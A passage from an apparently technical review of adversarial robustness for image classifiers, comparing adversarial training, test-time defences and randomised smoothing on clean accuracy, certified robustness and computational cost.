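TETRA raised the robust accuracy of one adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10 from 65.88% to 72.02% at 8/255, and from 27.21% to 49.21% under an ℓ2 budget of 1. However, Blau and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the underlying network and applied TETRA afterwards. The same kind of transfer test overstated the robustness of the stable neural ODE. Many of the attacked images probably lie just beyond the decision boundary, where a distance-based method can easily recover the correct class.

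Blau and colleagues designed one attack for a faster version of TETRA, which compares only the network's top-ranked classes. The attack pushes the correct class down the ranking so that the defence leaves it out of the comparison. On ImageNet, this kept the correct class out of the top 20 for about 2.5% more of the images than PGD did. The attack does not target the distance comparison itself. An adaptive attack on the full method would try to make the correct class further away than some wrong one.

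Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* that networks tend to assign very high confidence to their wrong predictions on attacked images, so the entropy of the predicted probabilities is low. Their method, REAL, first changes the image to raise the entropy, which should move the image back towards the decision boundary. It then lowers the entropy again, aiming to move the image into the correct class. Both stages also reduce the self-supervised loss described above, and the defence can repeat the cycle up to five times.

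Added to self-supervised purification on a ResNet-18, REAL raised the lowest accuracy across seven standard attacks from 51.02% to 58.29%. To their credit, Ma and colleagues also ran the BPDA attack from Croce's study:

| Under BPDA, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.0% | 17.2% |
| Self-supervised purification | 3.6% | 11.3% |
| With REAL added | 18.7% | 20.5% |

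On the larger network, the complete defence is only 3.3 points better than no defence. Ma and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to REAL making it "harder for attackers to identify the gradient direction". That is close to a definition of gradient masking, so an attack better suited to the two-stage process might remove the remaining improvement.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives up on reconstructing the image and builds a new classifier from votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far its answer can be trusted. It works like this:

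1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Classify every copy and take the most common class.
3. From the vote counts, calculate p, a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets that class. The bound holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%.
4. If p is above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below R can change the majority class, where

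R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so a share p of that distribution's values lie below Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst possible case. Moving the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. Among all classifiers that give the majority class a share p of the original cloud, the one that loses votes fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. Its share after the movement is

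Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

In the example, an attack of length 0.3 can reduce the majority from 90% to about 75%, and one of length 0.64 can reduce it to 50%. Any other classifier with the same p keeps at least as large a majority under the same attack, so the proof doesn't depend on how the network works.

Noise with σ = 0.5 is very heavy for pixel values between 0 and 1, and an ordinary network would misclassify most of the copies. Smoothing therefore usually needs a network trained on noisy images, or a denoiser in front of an ordinary one. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the majority class is correct and R is at least the stated radius. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, using a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reached 71% at the same radius in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for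 Free!* (2022), using a diffusion model in front of a stronger classifier, without retraining either network. Like DiffPure, their method combines a diffusion model with a classifier, but it denoises each copy in one step and takes a vote over many copies.

Because of that vote, the 71% is a certified lower bound on robust accuracy, apart from the small chance of error in estimating p. No attack within the radius can lower it, and true robust accuracy may be higher. DiffPure's 46% is an upper bound, which a better attack may lower again.

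The guarantee covers little of the usual ℓ∞ budget, however. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph by only 0.33/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.5, while the benchmark limit is 4/255. On CIFAR-10, the radius of 0.64 covers every ℓ∞ attack up to about 3/255. Certifying 8/255 in this way with σ = 0.5 would require a radius of 1.74, and therefore a p of about 0.9997.

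## How much accuracy on ordinary inputs does each approach cost?

Adversarial training typically lowers a classifier's clean accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the threat model. Most inference-time methods lower it by less than one point, but researchers usually add them to networks that adversarial training has already made less accurate. More training data has considerably reduced the accuracy loss, but researchers still disagree about whether it can be eliminated.

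### The gap to ordinary networks

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy, but not what the same network would have scored without adversarial training. Niklas Bunzel's *VanillaBench* makes this comparison for 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench. It subtracts the clean accuracy of several ordinary baselines from that of each robust network. Some baselines come from public leaderboards, such as the best ordinary network, the median one, and the best one from the year the robust network appeared. Another is an ordinary network with the same architecture, which comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training.

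| Benchmark | Robust networks | Mean gap, same or related architecture | Mean gap, same architecture only | Ten most robust networks against the best ordinary one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | −7.59 | −7.92 | −5.85 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | −3.50 | −4.04 | −5.70 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | −17.47 | −13.96 | −21.21 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | −8.52 | −8.52 | −13.06 |

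The last column reflects differences in architecture as well as training. Compared with the median ordinary network instead of the best, the ten most robust networks are about 5 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 15 points less accurate on CIFAR-100.

About half of the architecture matches are approximate. For example, nobody has published the accuracy of an ordinarily trained WideResNet-70-16, so Bunzel used that of WideResNet-40-8. This substitution makes little difference on CIFAR-10, but the CIFAR-100 figure of −17.47 looks too large. The most robust CIFAR-100 network has a clean accuracy of 75.13% and a listed gap of 20.21 points, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. That is WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The −13.96 in the next column avoids this problem, but it is based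 on only ten networks.

The comparison may also understate the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs, because about a quarter of the robust CIFAR networks had extra training data, which the matched ordinary networks generally did not. The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024, so the averages leave out more recent progress.

Wu and colleagues' adversarially trained vision transformer ViT-L/2, which is not on the leaderboard, has a clean accuracy of 95.76% on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.0% for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 and 99.5% for the best ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, the transformer's 82.45% is higher than the ordinary WideResNet's 80.75% but well below the record of 96.08%. Wu and colleagues did not train the same transformer on the same data without attacks, so we don't know exactly how much adversarial training reduced its accuracy.

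Even a modest loss can matter, because most inputs to a real system are not attacks. Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network is 7.9 percentage points less accurate than their standard one on clean images and 42.3 points more accurate under PGD. If q is the share of inputs under attack, the robust network makes fewer errors overall only when 42.3q exceeds 7.9(1 − q), or when q is above about 16%. A much lower share could still justify the robust network if the errors an attacker causes do more harm than ordinary ones.

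### Is the loss unavoidable?

Tsipras and colleagues argue that this loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. Suppose that in the earlier example, with one strong feature and fifty weak ones, the strong feature, worth 1, points to the correct class only 90% of the time. The weak features, worth 0.05 each, still always point to it. A classifier that gives all 51 features equal weight is then always right on clean inputs, because the weak features add up to 2.5 and outweigh the strong one even when it is wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature can't exceed 90% accuracy.

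An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.1 can turn every weak feature from 0.05 to −0.05. If an input's strong feature points to class A and its weak features point to class B, it could be an unaltered member of B with a misleading strong feature, or a member of A whose weak features an attacker has reversed. The two inputs are identical, so no classifier can tell them apart. A classifier that follows the weak features gets 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while one that follows the strong feature gets 90% for both.

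Tsipras and colleagues proved a general version for weak features that contain random noise. If the strong feature is right 90% of the time, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − d has robust accuracy of at most 9d. Clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 9%, and 95% limits it to 45%. More training data can't raise this limit, because it applies even to a classifier that knows the exact distribution of the inputs.

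They also found that adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, but reduced it with the full training set. This fits their explanation, since a network needs plenty of data to learn weak features that are useful but easy to attack.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real image classes don't overlap in this way. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest one with a different label. The smallest distance in the CIFAR-10 training set was 0.212, so any two images from different classes differ by at least 54 of the 255 steps in at least one pixel value. Attacks that change each pixel value by up to 0.031 could make two images identical only if the images were within 0.062 of each other. Classes in MNIST, SVHN and a reduced version of ImageNet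 were also far enough apart, after the researchers excluded a few duplicate or very noisy images.

They then proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. This classifier chooses the class whose nearest possible image is closest to the input. If an attacker moves a cat image by less than r, it is still less than r from the cat class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still labels it "cat".

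The proof is sound, but building its classifier requires knowledge of every possible image of each class. The distance measurements also cover only the images in the datasets, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. This is a serious limitation, because data from Tsipras's own example would pass the same test, even though a trade-off is certain there. The version described earlier has 10,000 weak features, noise with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker who can change each feature by 0.08. With so many features, chance alone would almost certainly make every pair of inputs from different classes in a sample of 50,000 differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, which is 25 times the distance of 0.16 that separation requires.

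Yang and colleagues have a better objection to the example itself: its attacker can move each weak feature by at least the full distance between the two class averages. Bartoldson's study with human viewers suggests that an attack at 8/255 can occasionally do something similar to the useful but invisible patterns in photographs, since some attacked CIFAR-10 images looked to people like another class. A small part of the accuracy loss at that budget may therefore be unavoidable.

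### The role of data and generalization

Much of the present loss, though, comes from poor generalization. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of clean test images. An ordinary network scored 100% and 93.81%. Under a ten-step PGD attack with perturbations of up to 0.031, the adversarially trained network had an even wider gap, with about 93% accuracy on training images and 43.5% on test images. Because the network was both accurate and robust on its training images, limited capacity was not the problem.

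If overfitting causes the loss, reducing overfitting should improve accuracy on both clean and adversarial images. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off randomly chosen activations during training. Adding it to TRADES on SVHN raised clean accuracy from 91.8% to 93.5% and accuracy under PGD from 58.1% to 63.2%. The results on CIFAR-10 were less consistent. TRADES with β = 6 gained 3.7 points under PGD and almost nothing on clean images, while plain adversarial training gained 1.7 points on clean images and lost 0.4 under PGD.

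Extra data has had a much larger effect. Wu and colleagues' smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, had a clean accuracy of 77.2% when trained on the CIFAR-10 images alone. Replacing 90% of the training mix with generated images raised that to 94.4% and increased accuracy under PGD by 17 points. Transformers need more data than most networks, so a WideResNet would probably improve less.

Theory also suggests that robust classifiers need more data than ordinary ones, even when the classes are well separated. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) studies classes that a straight boundary can separate with a gap on each side. The number of examples needed for ordinary learning doesn't depend on the number of values in each input, but the paper's lower bound for robust learning grows with it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also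 concludes that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalize, and emphasizes the amount of training data.

Neither result refutes Tsipras and colleagues, whose argument is about the accuracy loss that remains once there is enough training data. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still explains the trade-off using their theorem and the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, but notes that extra unlabelled data can improve the balance. It seems most plausible that poor generalization explains most of the accuracy loss in older CIFAR networks, and that nobody has yet measured how much would remain with unlimited data.

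### Choosing a balance with β

Developers can partly choose how much clean accuracy to give up. In TRADES, the constant β controls how heavily training penalizes different outputs for clean and attacked versions of an image. Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 with five values of β on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 4 | β = 5 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.21% | 94.35% | 94.07% | 93.39% | 93.07% |
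| Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | 71.22% | 71.31% | 71.06% | 70.98% | 70.69% |

Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points without improving robustness. Robust accuracy must fall at some value below 2, because β = 0 is ordinary training, but raising β beyond 3 did not help this network.

β affects smaller networks trained without generated images differently. In the original TRADES experiments, raising β from 1 to 5 lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy by about five points and raised its accuracy under PGD by six. When Yang and colleagues raised β from 1 to 6, accuracy under PGD rose from 43.7% to 48.6% and clean accuracy fell by only half a point. A value of β that suits one network can therefore lower another's clean accuracy more than necessary.

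The share of clean images in training has a similar effect. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes a method that randomly draws a perturbation budget during training, with zero as one option. Doubling the weight on zero raised a WideResNet-28-10's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.19% to 94.56% but lowered its accuracy under attack at 8/255 by 1.6 points. The same change improved both accuracies for a ResNet-18.

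### What inference-time methods add to the loss

The methods that alter activations or average over copies of the image mostly leave clean accuracy alone. All the networks below had adversarial training:

| Method | Network and dataset | Clean accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.68% | 93.63% |
| MeanSparse | WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 75.22% | 75.17% |
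| MeanSparse | Swin-L, ImageNet | 78.92% | 78.86% |
| Stochastic resonance | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.02% | 84.93% |
| Stochastic resonance | WideResNet-34 with TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 84.92% | 85.03% |
| Stochastic resonance | ResNet-18 with MART, CIFAR-10 | 83.07% | 82.70% |
| Averaging class scores over altered copies | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.02% | 85.25% |
| Stable neural ODE | WideResNet-34-10 with TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 85.48% | 85.18% |
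| Closed-loop control | PGD-trained network, CIFAR-10 | 83% | 80% |
| A3 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.04% | 84.37% |
| A3 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 59.26% | 57.50% |

These small losses come on top of the accuracy the network already lost in adversarial training, so the total loss from the defence is much larger. Amini and colleagues' ResNet-18 scored 94.36% on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training, 84.59% after adversarial training, and 84.32% once they added MeanSparse. Adversarial training accounts for 9.8 of the roughly ten points lost, and MeanSparse for 0.3.

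MeanSparse also loses little clean accuracy, because Amini and colleagues chose its threshold α to keep the loss small. Larger values can reduce clean accuracy much more. On one WideResNet variant trained on ImageNet, α = 0.5 reduced it from 73.6% to 61.8% and made the network less robust. A ConvNeXt-L lost only 1.1 points at the same setting, so α needs tuning for each network.

Developers train A3 together with the network, so its "before" and "after" accuracies come from two separately trained networks, and small differences may come from the training runs. Gonçalves and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 82.45% for the rival module CAS, 2.6 points below their network without a module. Lao and colleagues list 85.78% for CAS on the same kind of network, 0.8 points above their network without a module. A3's loss of 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 is well within that range. The other modules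 Gonçalves and colleagues retrained, FSR and CIFS, lost 2.3 and 4.4 points.

Averaging can slightly improve clean accuracy on networks without adversarial training. With 49 shifted copies, stochastic resonance raised it from 93.26% to 93.64% for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, and from 74.90% to 75.16% for a small vision transformer on ImageNet. Each copy shows the same object slightly differently, so averaging also cancels some of the network's ordinary errors.

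Purification is riskier for clean images because it changes every input, attacked or not. A diffusion model may remove a detail that the classifier needs or replace it with a plausible but different one. The size of the loss depends heavily on the method. On ImageNet, Lao and colleagues measured CLIP's clean accuracy at 49.3% with the counterattack defence TTC and 58.7% with the spectral method CSR. Unless CSR makes CLIP more accurate, TTC lowers clean accuracy by at least nine points. Averaging the features over shifted copies recovered 5.6 of those points.

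Randomised smoothing can lose accuracy because it has to classify noisy copies of the image. More noise allows a larger certified radius but makes those copies harder to recognise, so σ controls a trade-off much as β does. A strong denoiser reduces this loss. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues certified an ImageNet system at 71%, and its clean accuracy must be at least about that high because every certified image is also classified correctly without an attack. The adversarially trained ImageNet networks in *VanillaBench* average 73.1% clean accuracy.

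### Mixing a robust and an ordinary network

If adversarial training makes a network less accurate on clean images, an ordinary network can correct some of its mistakes. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, combine the class probabilities of one network of each kind:

p = (1 − α) · p_ordinary + α · p_robust

Here α lies between 0.5 and 1 and is unrelated to the α in MeanSparse. The method works, although the ordinary network in the mix is easy to fool, because robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Ordinary networks often give wrong answers on attacked images with near-total confidence.

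Bai and colleagues therefore give the ordinary network's chosen class a probability of 1, whatever that network's confidence. The ordinary network can then overrule the robust network only when the robust network's probability for its own preferred class exceeds its probability for the ordinary network's choice by less than (1 − α)/α, which is 0.25 when α = 0.8.

Suppose that a mixture weights the robust network's probabilities by 0.8 and the ordinary network's by 0.2. On a clean photograph of a cat, the robust network gives "dog" 45% and "cat" 40%, while the ordinary network correctly gives "cat" 100%. The mixture then gives "cat" 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 = 0.52 and "dog" 0.36. On an attacked photograph, the robust network might give "cat" 70% and "dog" 20%, while the attack causes the ordinary network to give "dog" 100%. The mixture still chooses "cat", with 0.56 against 0.36 for "dog".

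To make this work more often, MixedNUTS also transforms the robust network's scores. It standardizes them, pushes the low ones towards zero and raises the results to a power. This widens the top class's lead when the network is confident and narrows it when the network is not. The transformation has three adjustable parameters and almost never changes the robust network's answer. Neither network needs retraining, and a user can change α later to favour clean or robust accuracy.

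On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS raised clean accuracy by 7.86 points, from 75.22% to 83.08%, and lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 by 0.87 points, from 42.67% to 41.80%. Its clean and robust accuracies were 95.19% and 69.71% on CIFAR-10, and 81.48% and 58.50% on ImageNet.

These robust accuracies are more believable than those of many inference-time defences. Choosing a single class blocks the ordinary network's gradient, but Bai and colleagues designed attacks that get around this. Whatever the ordinary network outputs, no attack on the mixture can succeed if no allowed perturbation reduces the robust network's lead below (1 − α)/α. The mixture's robustness therefore depends mainly on how far an attack can reduce the lead of an adversarially trained network, which can be tested fairly reliably with standard attacks.

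Better training has since achieved much of the same improvement. ViT-L/2 beats MixedNUTS on both clean accuracy and robustness on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 it is 0.6 points less accurate on clean images but 2.3 points more robust. The two approaches can be combined, because MixedNUTS can use any robust network, including a transformer like ViT-L/2.

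## How much computation does each approach need?

Adversarial training requires roughly six to nine times as much computation for each training step, but the finished network runs at its normal speed. Inference-time methods need little or no training but add computation to every prediction. Some increase running time by about 2%, while others multiply it by several hundred.

### Counting the passes

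Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that training with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as standard training. Each attack step needs one forward and one backward pass, as does the weight update, so the multiple would be eleven if every backward pass took the same amount of computation. But the backward pass for a weight update computes gradients for both activations and weights, which takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. An attack needs no weight gradients, so its backward pass takes only about as much as a forward pass.

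Their count, with one forward pass as the unit, looks like this:

| Part of the step | Ordinary training | TRADES with ten attack steps |
|---|---|---|
| Attack steps, 2 units each | 0 | 20 |
| Output on the clean image, for the attack | 0 | 1 |
| Forward passes for the loss | 1 | 2 |
| Backward pass for the weights | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 27 |

TRADES doubles the last two parts because its loss uses both the clean and the attacked image. Plain PGD training uses only the attacked image, so training with ten attack steps takes 23 units, 7.7 times as much as ordinary training. With the seven steps that Mądry's group used, the ratio is 5.7.

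Setting robustness records also requires large networks and a lot of data. The network that reached 73.71% was trained on 500 million images, which took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations. That is roughly a thirtieth of Bartoldson's estimate for Llama 7B, a general-purpose language model, although the network only sorts small images into ten classes. The figure excludes the computation for generating the images and for the study's more than 200 other training runs. For the vision transformer that reached 74.97%, Wu and colleagues report a speed of 3.18 batches of 1,024 images per second on a TPU v4-256, a cluster of Google's AI chips. At that speed, 10,000 epochs take about 43 hours.

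Comparing the training computation of robust image classifiers with that of language models can easily mislead. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate training computation as 7,822 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of images. The usual estimate for language models is 6 × N × D, where D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text. The classifier constant is about 1,300 times larger, but adversarial training accounts for only a factor of nine. The remaining factor of about 145 comes from convolutions, which reuse each weight at many positions in an image, whereas a language model typically uses each weight once per token.

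We can roughly reproduce the 7,822. A WideResNet processes an image on a 32 × 32 grid, then 16 × 16, then 8 × 8, and each stage has about four times as many weights as the one before. An average weight is therefore used in about 146 multiplications per forward pass. Each multiplication comes with an addition, so a pass takes about 292 operations per weight, and 27 passes take about 7,900.

### Cheaper adversarial training

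"Fast" adversarial training, which uses one-step FGSM with a random start, cuts the computation from 23 units to 5. "Free" adversarial training uses each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights. It repeats this several times on the same batch, so the attack gets several steps without extra passes.

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty such methods using the same code and no extra data. These are some of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs:

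| Training method | Time | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6,954 s | 85.35% | 44.33% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 7,027 s | 82.36% | 50.49% |
| Free | 1,979 s | 75.20% | 44.34% |
| Fast | 1,902 s | 77.66% | 43.09% |
| N-FGSM, which starts from larger random noise | 1,941 s | 78.59% | 47.77% |
| GradAlign | 5,612 s | 79.39% | 47.99% |
| NuAT, which also penalizes inconsistent predictions | 2,937 s | 80.98% | 50.10% |

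Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or beat PGD training. That is true of the first row, but the second row is the fairer comparison because the single-step methods all used weight averaging. NuAT still offers a very good tradeoff against the second row, coming within 0.4 points in 42% of the time while also losing 1.4 points of clean accuracy.

Fast training takes less computation but is unreliable, as its robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across the three runs. Even FGSM without a random start scored 37.28%, presumably because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best on held-out attacked images, which avoided versions saved after robust accuracy collapsed. GradAlign prevents this collapse, known as catastrophic overfitting, but takes 80% as long as PGD training.

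Other methods attack fewer images or stop some attacks early. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) runs PGD only on images near the decision boundary, or on those that matter most for the weight update. According to the paper, stopping each attack early can leave the hardest images attacked too weakly and so limit the robustness that training can reach.

Fine-tuning starts from an already trained network, so it needs fewer epochs. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* spends one epoch measuring which weights receive the largest gradients on attacked images, then trains the top 5% and freezes the rest. On a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, this method trained 3.1 million weights and was slightly more robust than fine-tuning the whole network. LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen network, used 4.7 million weights and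 was 2.8 points less robust under 20-step PGD.

Updating only a few weights saves memory, because the computer stores gradients and optimizer data for only those weights. It doesn't reduce the number of operations per step, since the backward pass still computes the full gradient. Robustness is also far below the record. A fully fine-tuned transformer in the same study had 43.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD, while Wu's transformers, which were trained for much longer and with generated images, exceed 70% under AutoAttack.

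### Training a smaller network for longer

Developers can also use more computation in training to reduce the computation needed for each prediction. Under the scaling law described earlier, a smaller network can reach the same loss if it trains on more images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that halving the network's size from the most efficient combination of size and data requires only about 10% more training computation. The smaller network needs about 2.2 times as many images, but each one takes half as much computation.

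For a network trained on 500 million images, 10% more training computation is about 1.35 billion forward passes. Each prediction then saves half a pass, so the savings match the extra training after about 2.7 billion predictions. Few research networks will make that many, but the smaller network also uses less memory and makes predictions faster from the start.

Some earlier networks were so far from the efficient combination that a smaller network could perform at least as well. Bartoldson's network with 79 million weights, for instance, beat a larger record holder while using less than a third as much computation per prediction.

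### What inference-time methods add

MeanSparse is among the inference-time methods that need the least computation. In Amini and colleagues' experiments, the initial pass over the training images took 95 to 102 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 89 to 101 minutes on ImageNet. After that, the thresholding adds very little computation. Auto-PGD took 2–3% longer to run against the modified networks than against the originals. Finding a good threshold adds to the initial computation, because the developer has to attack the network once for each value tried.

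Stochastic resonance costs more because it runs at least part of the network on every shifted copy. Lao and colleagues timed it with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Largest shift, d | Copies | Network computation | Total time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 1 | 0.007 s | 0.095 s | 158 MB |
| 1 | 9 | 0.010 s | 0.114 s | 225 MB |
| 2 | 25 | 0.019 s | 0.133 s | 384 MB |
| 3 | 49 | 0.028 s | 0.158 s | 650 MB |

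(The paper's discussion gives 0.007 seconds as the time for d = 1, but its own measurements show that this is the time without any shifts.)

Forty-nine copies take only four times as long as one because the GPU processes many of them in parallel. A busy server would benefit less because it can already fill the GPU with different users' images, which the extra copies would displace. Total time rises by a smaller factor, from 0.095 to 0.158 seconds, because both figures include about 0.09 seconds of fixed overhead. Averaging at an early layer reduces the actual amount of computation.

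Methods that run an optimization loop are usually much slower. Croce and colleagues measured how long nine defences took compared with their underlying networks:

- The stable neural ODE took 2 times as long.
- The anti-adversary defence took 8 times as long.
- Closed-loop control took 59 times as long.
- Score-based purification took 176 times as long.
- Self-supervised purification took 518 times as long.

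The other four ranged from 4 to 407 times. These ratios depend on the hardware and on how well the code is optimized, so a twofold difference between methods means little. None of the nine methods made an already robust network more robust, despite the extra computation.

Later additions can slow such loops further. Ma and colleagues measured 0.69 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for self-supervised purification and 3.03 seconds after adding REAL's repeated corrections.

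### Diffusion purification and smoothing

The amount of computation diffusion purification needs depends mainly on the number of denoising steps. In *NADD* (2026), a purifier took 0.5 seconds with 10 steps and 10.2 seconds with 200 steps on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it took 1.2 and 24.7 seconds. *DRIFT* (2025) measured DiffPure at 5.5 to 17.1 seconds per ImageNet image, depending on how much noise DiffPure added, and found that it used about 7 gigabytes of memory. By comparison, the ResNet-50 in Lao's experiment classified an image in 0.007 seconds, though on different hardware.

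Some newer purifiers are much faster. *DBLP* (2025) trains a diffusion model to do the work of many denoising steps in very few, and purifies an image in 0.2 seconds. *Keep It Real* uses compression instead of diffusion. It cleaned 100 images in 1.5 seconds, and the classifier took another 0.5 seconds, so the defence made inference four times as long. One diffusion purifier took more than an hour for the same number of images, over 7,200 times as long as the classifier alone.

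Randomised smoothing needs far fewer noisy copies to predict a class than to certify it. If all n copies get the same label, the lower bound on that label's probability, at 99.9% confidence, is 0.001^(1/n). Showing that this probability exceeds 0.9 therefore takes at least 66 copies. The CIFAR-10 example at the end of the section on purification needed a probability of about 0.9997 to cover 8/255, which takes about 23,000 copies even if they all get the same label.

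*RRISE* (2026) cites a certification time of about 110 seconds per image for Cohen and colleagues' original method on a 2018 graphics card. Researchers have since tried using fewer copies for easy images and reusing results from related classifiers. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) reduces the number of forward passes needed for a label and certificate from 2,000 to 51, of which 50 are for the label. Its method certifies against insertions into the input instead of changes to pixel values. The guarantee is also weaker because it holds on average over inputs, not for each one.

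### When do predictions cost more than training?

Adversarial training requires a lot of computation once, while a method that runs the network 49 times adds 48 extra passes to every prediction. Wu and colleagues report that one prediction by a WideResNet-70-16 takes 38.81 billion operations. The 48 extra passes therefore add about 1.9 × 10¹² operations per prediction, so after roughly 5 × 10⁸ predictions they have used as much computation as a training run of 10²¹ operations.

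This shows only the order of magnitude, because the two figures come from different networks, and the training figure is for the larger one, WideResNet-94-16. The units probably differ too. Bartoldson's constant implies about 77 billion operations for one prediction by the smaller network, twice Wu's figure, which would fit if Wu and colleagues counted a multiplication and an addition together as one operation.

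Counting forward passes avoids both problems. Training the record network took 27 × 500 million, or 13.5 billion, passes. Dividing by 48 gives a break-even point of about 280 million predictions. A service that classifies 1,000 images per second would reach that number in just over three days, and a camera that classifies 30 frames per second would take about three and a half months. For a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD, the break-even point is 2.4 million predictions.

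In a heavily used system, inference soon takes more total computation than training, even if training took an extremely large amount. The two approaches don't give equal robustness, however, and they can be combined. Adding averaging to an adversarially trained network requires the extra computation of both.

### Does it help to make attacks slower?

Lao and colleagues report that a 100-step PGD attack takes eight times as long when it has to account for all the shifted copies. They count the extra time and memory the attack needs as an advantage of their defence.

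Averaging over 49 shifted copies of an image increases the attacker's work by about the same factor as the defender's, because each attack step uses the same 49 copies as a prediction. The defender also does the extra work on every image, while the attacker does it only on the images worth attacking. Websites, by contrast, often slow attackers down by storing passwords with a deliberately slow function, which a login runs once but someone guessing passwords may have to run billions of times.

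The delay is also short in absolute terms. A forward pass through all the copies takes 0.028 seconds and the backward pass takes about as long, so 100 steps take around six seconds per photograph. That could stop an attacker who has to alter live video between frames, but it won't stop one who can prepare an image in advance.

Memory requirements also do little to prevent attacks on diffusion-based purification. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) found that computing the gradient through just five denoising steps can take 25 gigabytes. The adjoint method avoids needing this much memory, although it doesn't make the attack faster.

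Slow defences are a bigger obstacle for researchers testing them, who have to attack hundreds or thousands of images. The attack that cut DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46%, for example, had to differentiate through the purifier 4,000 times per image. Croce and colleagues list long running times among the reasons such defences are hard to evaluate accurately. A slow defence may therefore keep a high published score only because nobody has run a strong enough attack on it.

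## Do inference-time methods work without adversarial training, and do the two add up?

Most inference-time methods give an ordinarily trained network little robustness against strong attacks. Some do make adversarially trained networks more robust, but on image classifiers the credible gains are only about one to three percentage points. Nearly all the large gains that researchers report for ordinarily trained networks come from tests using attacks that weren't designed to overcome the defence.

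### Ordinary networks

Amini and colleagues tried MeanSparse, which flattens small variations around each activation's mean, on a ResNet-18 with ordinary training and on one with adversarial training. These are the CIFAR-10 results under Auto-PGD, with the larger of the two thresholds they compared (α = 0.35):

| Budget | Ordinary network | With MeanSparse | Adversarially trained network | With MeanSparse |
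|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.36% | 93.61% | 84.59% | 83.51% |
| 1/255 | 49.09% | 56.36% | 81.10% | 79.60% |
| 2/255 | 4.86% | 14.52% | 77.72% | 76.47% |
| 4/255 | 0.00% | 0.03% | 68.88% | 68.80% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 0.01% | 49.12% | 51.36% |

The ordinary network gains almost ten points of accuracy at 2/255, but at 4/255 it classifies only three of the 10,000 test images correctly. The adversarially trained network loses a little accuracy at small perturbations and gains 2.2 points at 8/255.

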